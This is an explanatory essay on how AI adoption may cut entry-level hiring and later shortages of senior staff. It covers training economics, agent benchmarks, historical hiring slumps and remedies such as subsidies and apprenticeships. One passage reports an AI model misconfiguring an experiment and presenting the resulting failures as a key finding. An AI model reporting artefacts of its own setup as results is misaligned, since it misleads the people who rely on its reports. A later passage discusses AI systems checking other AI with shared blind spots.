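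On the same figures, cutting junior jobs is sometimes right for society as well as for the firm. The firm stops hiring once AI has reduced the value of a junior's work by more than about $6,700 a year, but society gains from training her until the reduction passes about $23,300. Between those two amounts, firms cut too much. Above $23,300, training her costs more than it is worth to society, so keeping the job to protect the pipeline would be wasteful. That limit is lower if people lose some of their value when they change jobs. At a reduction of $20,000, for example, society gains only if a leaver is worth at least $80,000 elsewhere.

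Nobody has measured these quantities across real firms, so the externality is a reason to expect too few junior jobs, but the size of the shortfall is unknown. The effect should be smallest for employers that keep most of their trainees. In the example, the firm would hire the junior despite AI if she were more than 90% likely to stay. The company Brown described, which was hiring more juniors to secure its future leaders, presumably expects many of them to stay.

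Firms trained too little long before AI, but people still learned because firms needed junior work done and doing it taught them. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) calls the loss of this by-product a second market failure, on top of the undertraining Becker described. The distinction matters because a company can stop training people without deciding to, by buying software that does the junior work.

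### When the training bargain survives

A junior could in principle keep her job by accepting less pay. In the example, a cut of about $13,300 a year for three years would make the firm willing to hire her again, and she might recover the money later through higher earnings. But she has rent to pay, the law may set a minimum wage, and a bank may be reluctant to lend to her because it can't repossess her skills if she defaults.

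AI may also make trained people more valuable, which would give firms more reason to train juniors. If the junior's later value rose from $100,000 to $180,000, the firm would break even on her despite the lost routine work. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out how large this gain has to be. They divide what a fully trained person produces with AI by what AI produces alone, and call the result the expertise leverage ratio. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below *e*, this is not guaranteed. Training gets shorter because the master has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships altogether.

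The constant looks odd in a theory of office work, but a simplified version of the model shows where it comes from. A master has to pass on knowledge slowly, because an apprentice who has learned everything can leave. Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year, both sides discount the future at a rate *i*, and the apprentice has *s* years to go. She will stay only if what she can produce alone today is no more than e^(−is). During an apprenticeship of T years, the master collects her output, which is worth this much at the start:

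master's gain = T × e^(−iT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of the apprentice's work, but the master must start the apprentice with less knowledge. The master gains most when the length of training, T, equals 1/i, where i is the discount rate. The apprentice then starts at e^(−1), or about 37%, of a trained person's output. At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years.

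If AI alone produces less than that 37%, she is useful from her first day and the master can keep the old arrangement. If AI produces half of what a trained person does, the ratio is 2. She isn't useful until she reaches AI's level, so the master has to start her at that level, and the apprenticeship lasts about three and a half years. Another version of *Training in the Age of AI*, subtitled "A Theory of Career Viability", defines the ratio by comparing the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The two definitions are equivalent in the simplified model.

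The result suggests that AI threatens training most in occupations where experienced people add little to what the software does alone. By this measure, surgeons' training looks safe, but translators' training may be at risk.

### Who the juniors learn from

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which automation can slow economic growth without reducing entry-level employment. The total number of junior jobs may therefore be the wrong thing to watch. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for. Growth comes from the best experts, who each teach several novices.

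Suppose a leading engineer with a skill of 10 has four juniors, and a mediocre one with a skill of 6 can't attract any. AI takes over half the routine work, so the leading engineer keeps only two juniors. The other two go to the mediocre engineer, who can now form a team. Output rises at once because a second team is working. There are still four junior jobs, but the next generation has an average skill of 8 instead of 10. The displaced juniors would pay to stay with the better teacher, but they have no savings and can offer only their work, which AI has made less valuable.

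AI could also have the opposite effect by saving the leading engineer so much supervision time that she runs more projects and takes on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, and mentions reports of graduates going to mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. Those reports are anecdotal, and nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went. But if Ide is right, employment figures will miss some of the harm.

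*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites the 2025 version of Ide's work for an estimate that lost learning could reduce productivity growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. If that is a yearly loss, output after 20 years would be about 1% lower at the bottom of the range and nearly 7% lower at the top, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Whether firms will need as many seniors

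A smaller supply of seniors causes a shortage only if firms' demand for them doesn't fall by as much. In the pipeline example, the firm has 14 fewer seniors by 2037, which would not be a shortage if AI had by then reduced its need for them by 7%. If AI instead makes experienced people more useful and the firm wants 10% more of them, it will be 35 short.

So far, demand for experienced people has held up. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown in the Stanford data, and senior employment at AI adopters has kept rising in the Harvard data. But managers may be changing their minds. In the survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), published in November, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years. In the study's experiment, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior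 when the tasks needed judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. That difference is noticeable but leaves many managers open to the idea even for complex work.

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, which it published on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026), are the strongest evidence that AI is moving into skilled work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

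OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Watching for problems is the sort of work a senior gives to a junior, and a senior still has to choose the tasks and judge the results. Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development" in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

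Asked a hypothetical question in the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The researchers work for a company that sells the agents, but they and their colleagues are highly skilled, so the answer suggests that AI may replace more than junior work.

The research group Epoch AI was less impressed when it tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to employees, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

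One of the mistakes shows why that last third matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first, but someone who had never run such an experiment might have believed the finding.

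Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the first round because AI usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

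Tax work shows a similar weakness. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a test built from 50 realistic client files. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI correctly said that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked. The omission is clear, though Surge AI has some interest in finding such gaps because it sells human expertise to AI developers.

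In late 2026, AI can do a growing share of skilled tasks, but it still needs people who can tell when the result is wrong. That supports the warning for now. It is much weaker evidence about 2033, when this year's recruits will become senior, because nobody can predict what AI will do in seven years from success rates that double in seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure.

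A firm that trains too many juniors wastes some money, but one that trains too few because it expected AI to do senior work can't get the missing people for seven years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers what happens if the people who can check AI disappear and other AI systems take over the checking. If an AI gets one answer in 100 wrong and a human reviewer misses one error in 100, one answer in 10,000 is wrong and goes unnoticed, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer is another AI with exactly the same blind spots, every error gets through. A single firm may be able to tolerate this risk, but the paper is right to treat it as a public concern too, because a tax office or a power grid could depend on the same few systems.

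### Whether careers can be shorter

A smaller intake might be enough if people became senior faster. If one firm cut the time to seniority from seven years to six, it would get 22 seniors a year from 84 recruits a year, slightly more than it previously got from 100, because each class would have one less year to lose people.

An occupation gains much less, because most of those people would have stayed in it at another firm. In the earlier example, where 95% stay in the occupation each year, the path to seniority would have to shrink from seven years to about three and a half to make up for the smaller intake.

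There is little evidence that AI helps juniors learn faster. Juniors at the AI adopters in the Harvard study became slightly more likely to be promoted, but firms can promote people before they are ready. The junior patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI but showed no average gain when they worked without it. Garicano and Rayo predict shorter apprenticeships when AI is strong, but only because the master has less to sell, not because the apprentice learns faster.

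Some experience also can't be hurried. Auditors learn to recognize a company heading for bankruptcy by seeing a few fail, and in a good economy that may take years. Simulated cases could help, as they do for pilots, but for now a firm would be optimistic to plan on halving the time.

### What earlier hiring slumps left behind

Oil companies cut their recruitment of geologists and engineers sharply after the price of oil collapsed in 1986, and American petroleum engineering courses lost most of their students. When the price recovered in the 2000s, the industry had many people close to retirement, plenty of beginners and too few mid-career staff. It called the coming wave of retirements the "great crew change". Companies raised pay, kept people on past retirement age and recruited abroad. The shortage was expensive, but companies kept producing oil.

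This is roughly what the pipeline model predicts. But the oil slump isn't a clean test of the model, because companies also laid off experienced staff in the 1980s, and demand in the 2000s grew faster than most of them expected.

Britain came closer to losing a skill altogether, in submarine building. After the Vanguard class, it designed no new submarines for years, and many of the designers left. The next programme, the Astute class, ran years late and well over budget, and the builder, BAE Systems, had to bring in help from the American yard Electric Boat. Specialists in a small field are the hardest to replace because there may be no competitor to hire them from. Britain could get help because American yards had stayed busy. If AI leads employers everywhere to train fewer people at the same time, no such outside help will be available.

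In Japan, companies across a range of industries hired far fewer graduates from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, a period the Japanese call the "employment ice age". Large Japanese firms traditionally recruit straight from university and promote from within, so many later had few people in their forties to promote to manager. An American firm would have hired more of its managers from outside.

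These cases are well known because a shortage followed. Employers in many countries also cut graduate hiring after the 2008 financial crisis, but few people trace a lasting shortage of specialists to those years. History therefore supports a limited version of the warning. A long hiring slump can leave a costly gap if demand recovers, especially in small fields and in firms that don't hire experienced people from outside, but there is no sign in this history that large occupations run out of leaders.

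### What a weak start costs graduates

People who fail to get a first job, or get a worse one, lose earnings that no firm's accounts include. In a 2012 study, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian men who left college between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than they would have otherwise. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, adding up to nearly half a year's pay.

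Much of the recovery came from graduates moving to better employers. When a recession ends, large firms start hiring again. If AI has permanently removed some of the junior jobs at those firms, graduates will have fewer places to move to, and the loss could last longer than it did in Canada. But a recession hurts almost every kind of employer, while young people's employment has been growing in jobs less exposed to AI.

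A poor first job can affect skill as well as pay. Ide cites research by Paul Oyer and Jaime Arellano-Bover showing that hiring conditions can change where young people get their first job, with lasting effects on what they earn and learn. In an international comparison, Arellano-Bover found that people who entered a weak labour market did worse on literacy and numeracy tests decades later. He suggests that fewer of them had started at large firms, which tend to train people more. The missing seniors in the pipeline example may therefore include people who found work at firms that gave them little training.

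### The fall in computing students

Students have already reacted. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so most of the students who turned away from computing still went to college. Enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. These figures are preliminary, and final figures are due in January.

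A 12% fall in total enrolment can reflect a larger fall among new students. If a four-year course has 100 students in each year and nobody drops out or changes subject, the total of 400 can fall by 12% in a single autumn only if the new class is about half the size of the one that just graduated. Some students do switch out of computing in later years, so the actual fall in new students was probably smaller than that.

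The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the causes of the year's enrolment trends, along with the cost of college and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. The loan limits may account for part of the decline in graduate enrolment, but they can't explain why undergraduates are leaving computing.

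Fewer students won't reduce hiring much at first, since employers have far more applicants than jobs. The decline will matter if employers later want more juniors. A student who chooses nursing over computing in 2026 would have graduated around 2030 and become a senior programmer around 2037, so firms can't reverse that choice by advertising more jobs in 2031. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman described a similar cycle among American engineers. Students choose degrees based on the current job market but graduate years later, so a shortage attracts too many students and the resulting glut then drives too many away. According to Ide's summary, Friebel and colleagues (2026) find something similar inside firms, where AI can cause hiring freezes followed by swings in the balance of juniors to seniors.

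American computing went through something similar after the dot-com crash, when the number of computing degrees fell from nearly 60,000 in 2004 to under 40,000 in 2009. Software companies still grew rapidly in the following decade, partly by hiring immigrants and people who had studied other subjects, and by offering high pay. They also had many experienced programmers from the 1990s boom, and they still needed beginners to write the simpler code.

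## What employers, schools and governments can do

If AI takes over the simple work that beginners used to learn from, someone has to decide to train them and pay for it.

The WEF and PwC set out aims under each of their four dimensions. Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert (2026), in *A framework for safeguarding and reinventing early career pathways*, want employers to keep ways into work open, adapt junior roles to AI and go on producing senior staff. Beatove Moreale and Leliaert add that people should build skills through varied experience instead of moving up a fixed series of jobs. They also want employers and educators to agree on clearer signs that a graduate is ready for a job, and to open other routes into employment.

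Few people would object to these aims, but they don't give managers or ministers specific steps to take. The possible remedies are easier to judge when grouped by the problem they would solve.

| Problem | Possible remedies |
|---|---|
| Too few junior posts | Hiring pledges, wage subsidies, lower payroll taxes, job guarantees |
| Poor learning in those posts | Drafting by hand first, reviewing AI output, pairing with seniors, rotations |
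| People leaving after training | Repayment contracts, training levies |
| Graduates who don't match the work | Placements during degrees, apprenticeships |

Better training may do nothing to restore the number of junior jobs. A firm that used to hire 100 juniors could hire only 50 and still train them well.

### Learning during the working week

Hannah Calhoon, who runs AI at the job site Indeed, suggests a "human first" rule, among other proposals, in the article by Humphries. Junior staff would have to research or draft something by hand before they could use AI to refine it.

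Suppose a junior analyst writes ten client notes a week, each of which takes three hours by hand or half an hour with AI. Writing all ten with AI would take her five hours. If the rule applied to a fifth of her work, she would write two by hand and eight with AI, which would take ten hours. A firm might accept the extra five hours a week for a year or two, but few would accept the extra 25 hours needed to write all ten by hand.

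Nobody has measured the effect of this rule in an office. Most experiments on learning with AI support it, because people kept learning when they still had to think about the problem themselves. But the law students who used AI early on to pull material together later did better than the others, even when they worked without AI, so a firm that bans AI from the research stage could be banning it where it helps most.

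Calhoon also suggests making juniors "editors" who check and improve what AI produces. In June, the World Economic Forum similarly proposed that when AI takes over a task, the firm turn it into an exercise in which a junior tests the assumptions, justifies the decision and passes unusual cases to someone senior. This should appeal to employers, since someone has to check the work anyway.

People are bad at finding rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If a junior employee reviews 200 invoices a week from software that is right 99% of the time, about two will contain mistakes, and she may well miss one.

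Her supervisor could plant ten more. She would then have 12 to find, and the firm would know how many of the planted ones she missed. Airports already train security staff this way. Their software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

Calhoon's third idea is to pair juniors with senior staff to solve problems using AI. The Japanese advertising group dentsu is trying something similar. Takuya Kodama, its "chief AI master", told Humphries that some new hires in its creative teams now work directly with senior leaders so they build broad abilities early. He said dentsu is "still learning what works".

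There is good evidence for pairing in general, though not for pairing with AI. In an experiment published in 2020, Jason Sandvik and three other economists encouraged agents at an American sales call centre to seek advice from a randomly chosen colleague in structured meetings. These agents raised their sales by more than 24%, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. I expect a smaller gain in auditing or law, because selling by telephone gives quick results that a colleague can easily advise on. Pairing also takes a lot of senior staff's time. A senior who spends two hours a week with each of four juniors gives up a fifth of a 40-hour week.

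Angie Kamath, a dean at New York University, wants firms to protect rotations, in which a trainee moves between departments. A trainee accountant might spend six months each on audits, tax and failing companies, and so see a bankruptcy years earlier than she might have in a single department. But each move makes her a beginner again, and the department that has just trained her loses her.

PwC has also broadened what its recruits do in their early years, Peter Brown told the World Economic Forum in an interview. He said the firm once had at least 17 or 18 entry-level schemes and now has about five, though he did not claim that PwC had solved the problem. Having fewer schemes seems to conflict slightly with his call for a variety of routes into work, but five broad schemes may admit a wider range of people than 18 narrow ones.

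The staffing company Randstad requires all its employees to take an AI course and is drawing up a "job architecture", a map of the skills each job needs. Both may be useful, but neither is specifically for juniors. The Australian accounting network Plus More does more to teach judgement. According to Human Resources Director's *AI adoption challenges HR leaders to rebuild the entry-level pipeline* (2026), it teaches staff when they can't trust AI's output, alongside its ordinary software training.

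The same article reports a survey in which 80% of young leaders said AI gave them knowledge they would once have needed years to gain. The patent lawyers' experiment is a reason to check whether they are right. The World Economic Forum proposes increasing responsibility in stages, from supervised, low-stakes decisions to full independence. At an accounting firm, a junior might approve expenses of up to £500 at first, then up to £5,000 after a year if a supervisor's checks show that she gets them right.

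Randstad, dentsu, PwC and Plus More describe what they do but give no test scores, promotion rates or retention figures for the juniors involved. Outsiders can't check later on the companies that Brown praised for hiring 25% more juniors and for teaching programmers to code by hand, because those companies are anonymous. The WEF and PwC therefore have examples of what companies are trying but no evidence that it works.

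Two newer projects could produce evidence, but neither has reported results. The World Economic Forum's *Talent readiness for the next generation* invites employers and universities to run pilots in a "First Mile Sandbox". *Advancing AI-Resilient Early-Career Pathways* (2026), from the American non-profit JFF, describes a similar effort that brings together organisations trying new kinds of work-based learning. A firm with 60 recruits could easily run a convincing pilot by applying the human-first rule to a randomly chosen 30, then giving all 60 the same flawed file after a year and counting the errors each group finds.

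### Firms that say they are hiring more juniors

IBM is the best-known company to have promised more junior jobs. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said it was tripling entry-level hiring, including of software developers. IBM says the plan covers hiring in the United States in 2026. LaMoreaux predicted that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring in this environment" (Fortune, 2026).

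Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reports that IBM rewrote its entry-level jobs because its human resources chief believes AI can do most of those that existed two or three years ago. IBM's junior developers now spend less time on routine coding.

The announcement is hard to assess because IBM declined to give hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. Tripling could mean going from 300 hires to 900 or from 3,000 to 9,000. The starting point may have been low, since IBM's chief executive said in 2023 that the company would slow or stop hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. IBM has not published the number of juniors it has hired since February. It also sells AI to companies that worry about their staff, which may give it a reason to publicize the plan, but few firms would rewrite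 every junior job just for publicity.

Cloudflare, an American internet company, set a target that is easier to check. In September 2025 it said it aimed to take on 1,111 interns during 2026. Interns aren't permanent staff, however, so how many of them get jobs afterwards matters more.

A firm that hires more beginners while its competitors don't risks training people for them. If IBM's rivals hire no beginners in 2026, they can try to recruit IBM's in 2029. In return, IBM can choose among good graduates whom other firms have turned away. Whether that is enough to justify the hiring depends mainly on how many of them stay. In the training example, the firm hired the junior only if she was more than 90% likely to stay.

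### Paying employers to hire

Governments can cover a firm's expected loss on hiring a junior. In that example, the firm expected to lose $40,000 on a junior whose training would leave society $10,000 better off, so a $40,000 subsidy would get her hired.

The main objection is that employers also collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway, which economists call deadweight. Suppose firms plan to hire 1,000 juniors, and a subsidy of $10,000 each persuades them to hire 100 more. The government pays for 1,100, so each additional job costs it $110,000. Paying only for hires above last year's number would cost less, but growing firms would still collect money for hires they had already planned, and a firm that had just halved its intake could qualify easily.

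Sweden ran one of the largest tests. From 2007 it cut the payroll tax on young workers in stages, from about 31% of their pay to about 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that this raised young people's employment rate by two to three percentage points. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz found a smaller effect and estimated that each extra job cost more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage. The tax cut was so expensive partly because it applied to every young employee, not only new hires.

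In a later study, however, Saez and his colleagues found that the effect doubled over time and lasted for years after Sweden abolished the tax cut. An estimate based on the early years therefore overstates the cost per job. Sweden introduced another temporary cut in April 2026, for workers aged 19 to 23. Many Swedes are older than that when they finish a degree, so the new cut will do little for graduate hiring.

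Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that a French hiring subsidy for small firms during the 2009 recession created jobs cheaply, largely because it was unexpected, temporary and limited to low-wage jobs. They estimated that a permanent subsidy would cost much more per job. If AI permanently reduces the value of junior office work, a temporary subsidy will only delay the cuts in graduate hiring.

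A job guarantee avoids much of the spending on people who would have been hired anyway, because it is limited to those who have been out of work for some time. Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which began in 2009, paid for six-month jobs of at least 25 hours a week, mostly for people aged 18 to 24. Two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job than similar people who had not taken part, according to the government's 2012 evaluation. Many of the jobs were in charities and public bodies, so the result is weak evidence of how a guarantee would work for trainee analysts. In December 2025 the British government announced a similar guarantee, to begin in spring 2026, for people aged 18 to 21 who have spent 18 months on benefits and looking for work. Most new graduates are too old for it or haven't been unemployed for long enough.

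Age limits on hiring subsidies also shift jobs between groups. Adecco Group's *The shrinking ladder* (2026) points out that first-time job seekers compete with career changers and women returning after a break, whom most existing schemes overlook. It reports that the share of new American hires aged 25 or under fell from 14.9% in 2022 to 8.8% in 2025. A subsidy for the young might reverse some of that fall simply by giving a 23-year-old a job that would otherwise have gone to a 45-year-old.

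### Apprenticeships and training levies

An apprenticeship combines a paid job with training for a recognised qualification. It lowers the employer's cost in the way Becker described, because apprentices accept less pay while they learn. In Britain, the minimum wage since April 2026 has been £12.71 an hour for workers aged 21 and over but £8.00 for apprentices in their first year. For someone working 35 hours a week, the difference is about £8,600 a year.

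The research company Mathematica evaluated registered apprenticeships in ten American states in 2012. Apprentices earned $6,595 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not taken part. But employers choose their apprentices and probably pick people who would have earned more anyway.

A randomised trial of Year Up, an American programme for people aged 18 to 24 on low incomes, avoids that problem. Participants spent six months in a classroom and six months on a work placement, often in IT support or finance. David Fein and Jill Hamadyk reported in 2018 that participants earned 53% more than the control group in the sixth and seventh quarters after enrolling. The programme cost about $28,000 a person, and employers paid more than half of that. This is the best evidence here that a year of preparation can get young people into office jobs. But the trial began in 2013,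 and IT support is now the kind of work that AI does well.

Apprenticeships can grow quickly when the state subsidises them, as they did in France. From 2020 the French government gave employers up to €8,000 for each new apprentice. New contracts rose from under 400,000 in 2019 to about 850,000 in 2023, and most of the growth was among students in higher education. The economist Bruno Coquet has argued that much of the money went to students who would have found work anyway, and the government has since cut the subsidy.

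A levy deals more directly with firms that recruit other firms' trainees, because all large employers pay it, even those that train no one. Since 2017 British employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million, so a firm with a wage bill of £23 million pays £100,000 a year. In England, firms could spend the money only on training apprentices until April 2026, when the government began to allow certain short courses too.

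The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by 24% in the apprenticeship levy's first full year, from about 495,000 to 376,000. The government had also tightened the rules on training and made smaller firms pay part of the cost, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. Many employers used the money to train existing staff, so they got some benefit from the levy without hiring beginners.

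The levy also doesn't cover wages. It pays only for teaching and assessment, but the firm in the training example lost money because its junior produced less than she was paid. In January 2026 the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 or over, to save money for younger people and lower-level courses. Accounting firms had used these apprenticeships to train graduates. Ministers may be right that the firms can afford the courses themselves, but the change makes graduate trainees more expensive just as AI is taking over some of their work.

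### Keeping people after training

An employer can also protect its spending on training by making trainees repay the cost if they leave early. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied an American trucking company that introduced such contracts. Fewer drivers quit after training, and the company made more profit from training them, but the drivers were worse off.

That last finding explains why some governments restrict these contracts. A trainee who owes her employer $20,000 can't easily leave a bad manager. California banned most such contracts from January 2026, with exceptions that include approved apprenticeships. The apprenticeship exception is sensible because an apprentice at least leaves with a qualification that other employers recognise.

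### Work placements and education

Students can use placements to get the experience that employers ask for before they need a job. In an American experiment published in 2016, John Nunley and colleagues sent employers thousands of invented CVs. Those that listed an internship received about 14% more interview requests. If 100 CVs without an internship bring in 16 interviews, 100 with one would bring in about 18, which is a useful gain but not enough to make up for a weak job market.

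Nils Saniter and Thomas Siedler studied what happened when German universities introduced or dropped compulsory internships. Students who did an internship because of these rules later earned about 6% more. The gain was larger in subjects that don't lead to an obvious career, so a history student probably has more to gain from a placement than an engineering student.

Universities can require placements, but they depend on employers to offer them. British employers have cut placements while applications have risen, and a student who can't find a compulsory one will graduate late. Kamath also warns that first-generation professionals and people without good contacts lose most when entry routes narrow. Requiring students to find their own placements would therefore favour those with well-connected parents.

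Teaching students more about AI seems less promising. In Drexel LeBow's *Early Career Skills Outlook* (2026), employers valued reliability, professionalism and ethical judgement most, and said that beginners typically pick up technical and AI skills after they are hired. Drexel is known for its students' long work placements, so it has reason to welcome this finding, but 81% of employers also told the WEF and PwC that they prioritised applied experience.

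Governments have put much of their effort into training courses. In January 2026 the British government set a target of training 10 million workers in AI by 2030 and created a unit to study AI's effect on jobs. Since July 2026, low-income students in the United States have been able to use federal Pell grants for job-training courses as short as eight weeks. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% find work. That is a stricter test than most companies in this debate have set for their own training, although a college could pass it by admitting only people who would have found work anyway.

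### Jobs with little left to teach

Some junior jobs may not be worth saving. Sam Kidd, who runs the legal software company LawVu, told Human Resources Director that lawyers often recall years spent gathering documents in a research room. "Were you really learning anything there?" he asked. He thinks they learned by being in the office, listening to conversations and hearing how deals were put together.

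Kidd sells software that reduces such work, so he has a commercial reason to play down its value. But if he is right, a firm could give the documents to AI and take junior staff to meetings instead, where they would learn more. Clients might not pay for juniors to sit and listen, however, and the fees for document work used to cover their salaries.

Governments could subsidise training for graduates, as the American government already does in medicine. It pays hospitals billions of dollars a year towards training new doctors, because everyone will need doctors later and no single hospital can be sure of keeping those it trains. It would be harder to persuade taxpayers to do the same for auditors, at least until a large company collapses after poorly trained auditors miss the problems in its accounts.
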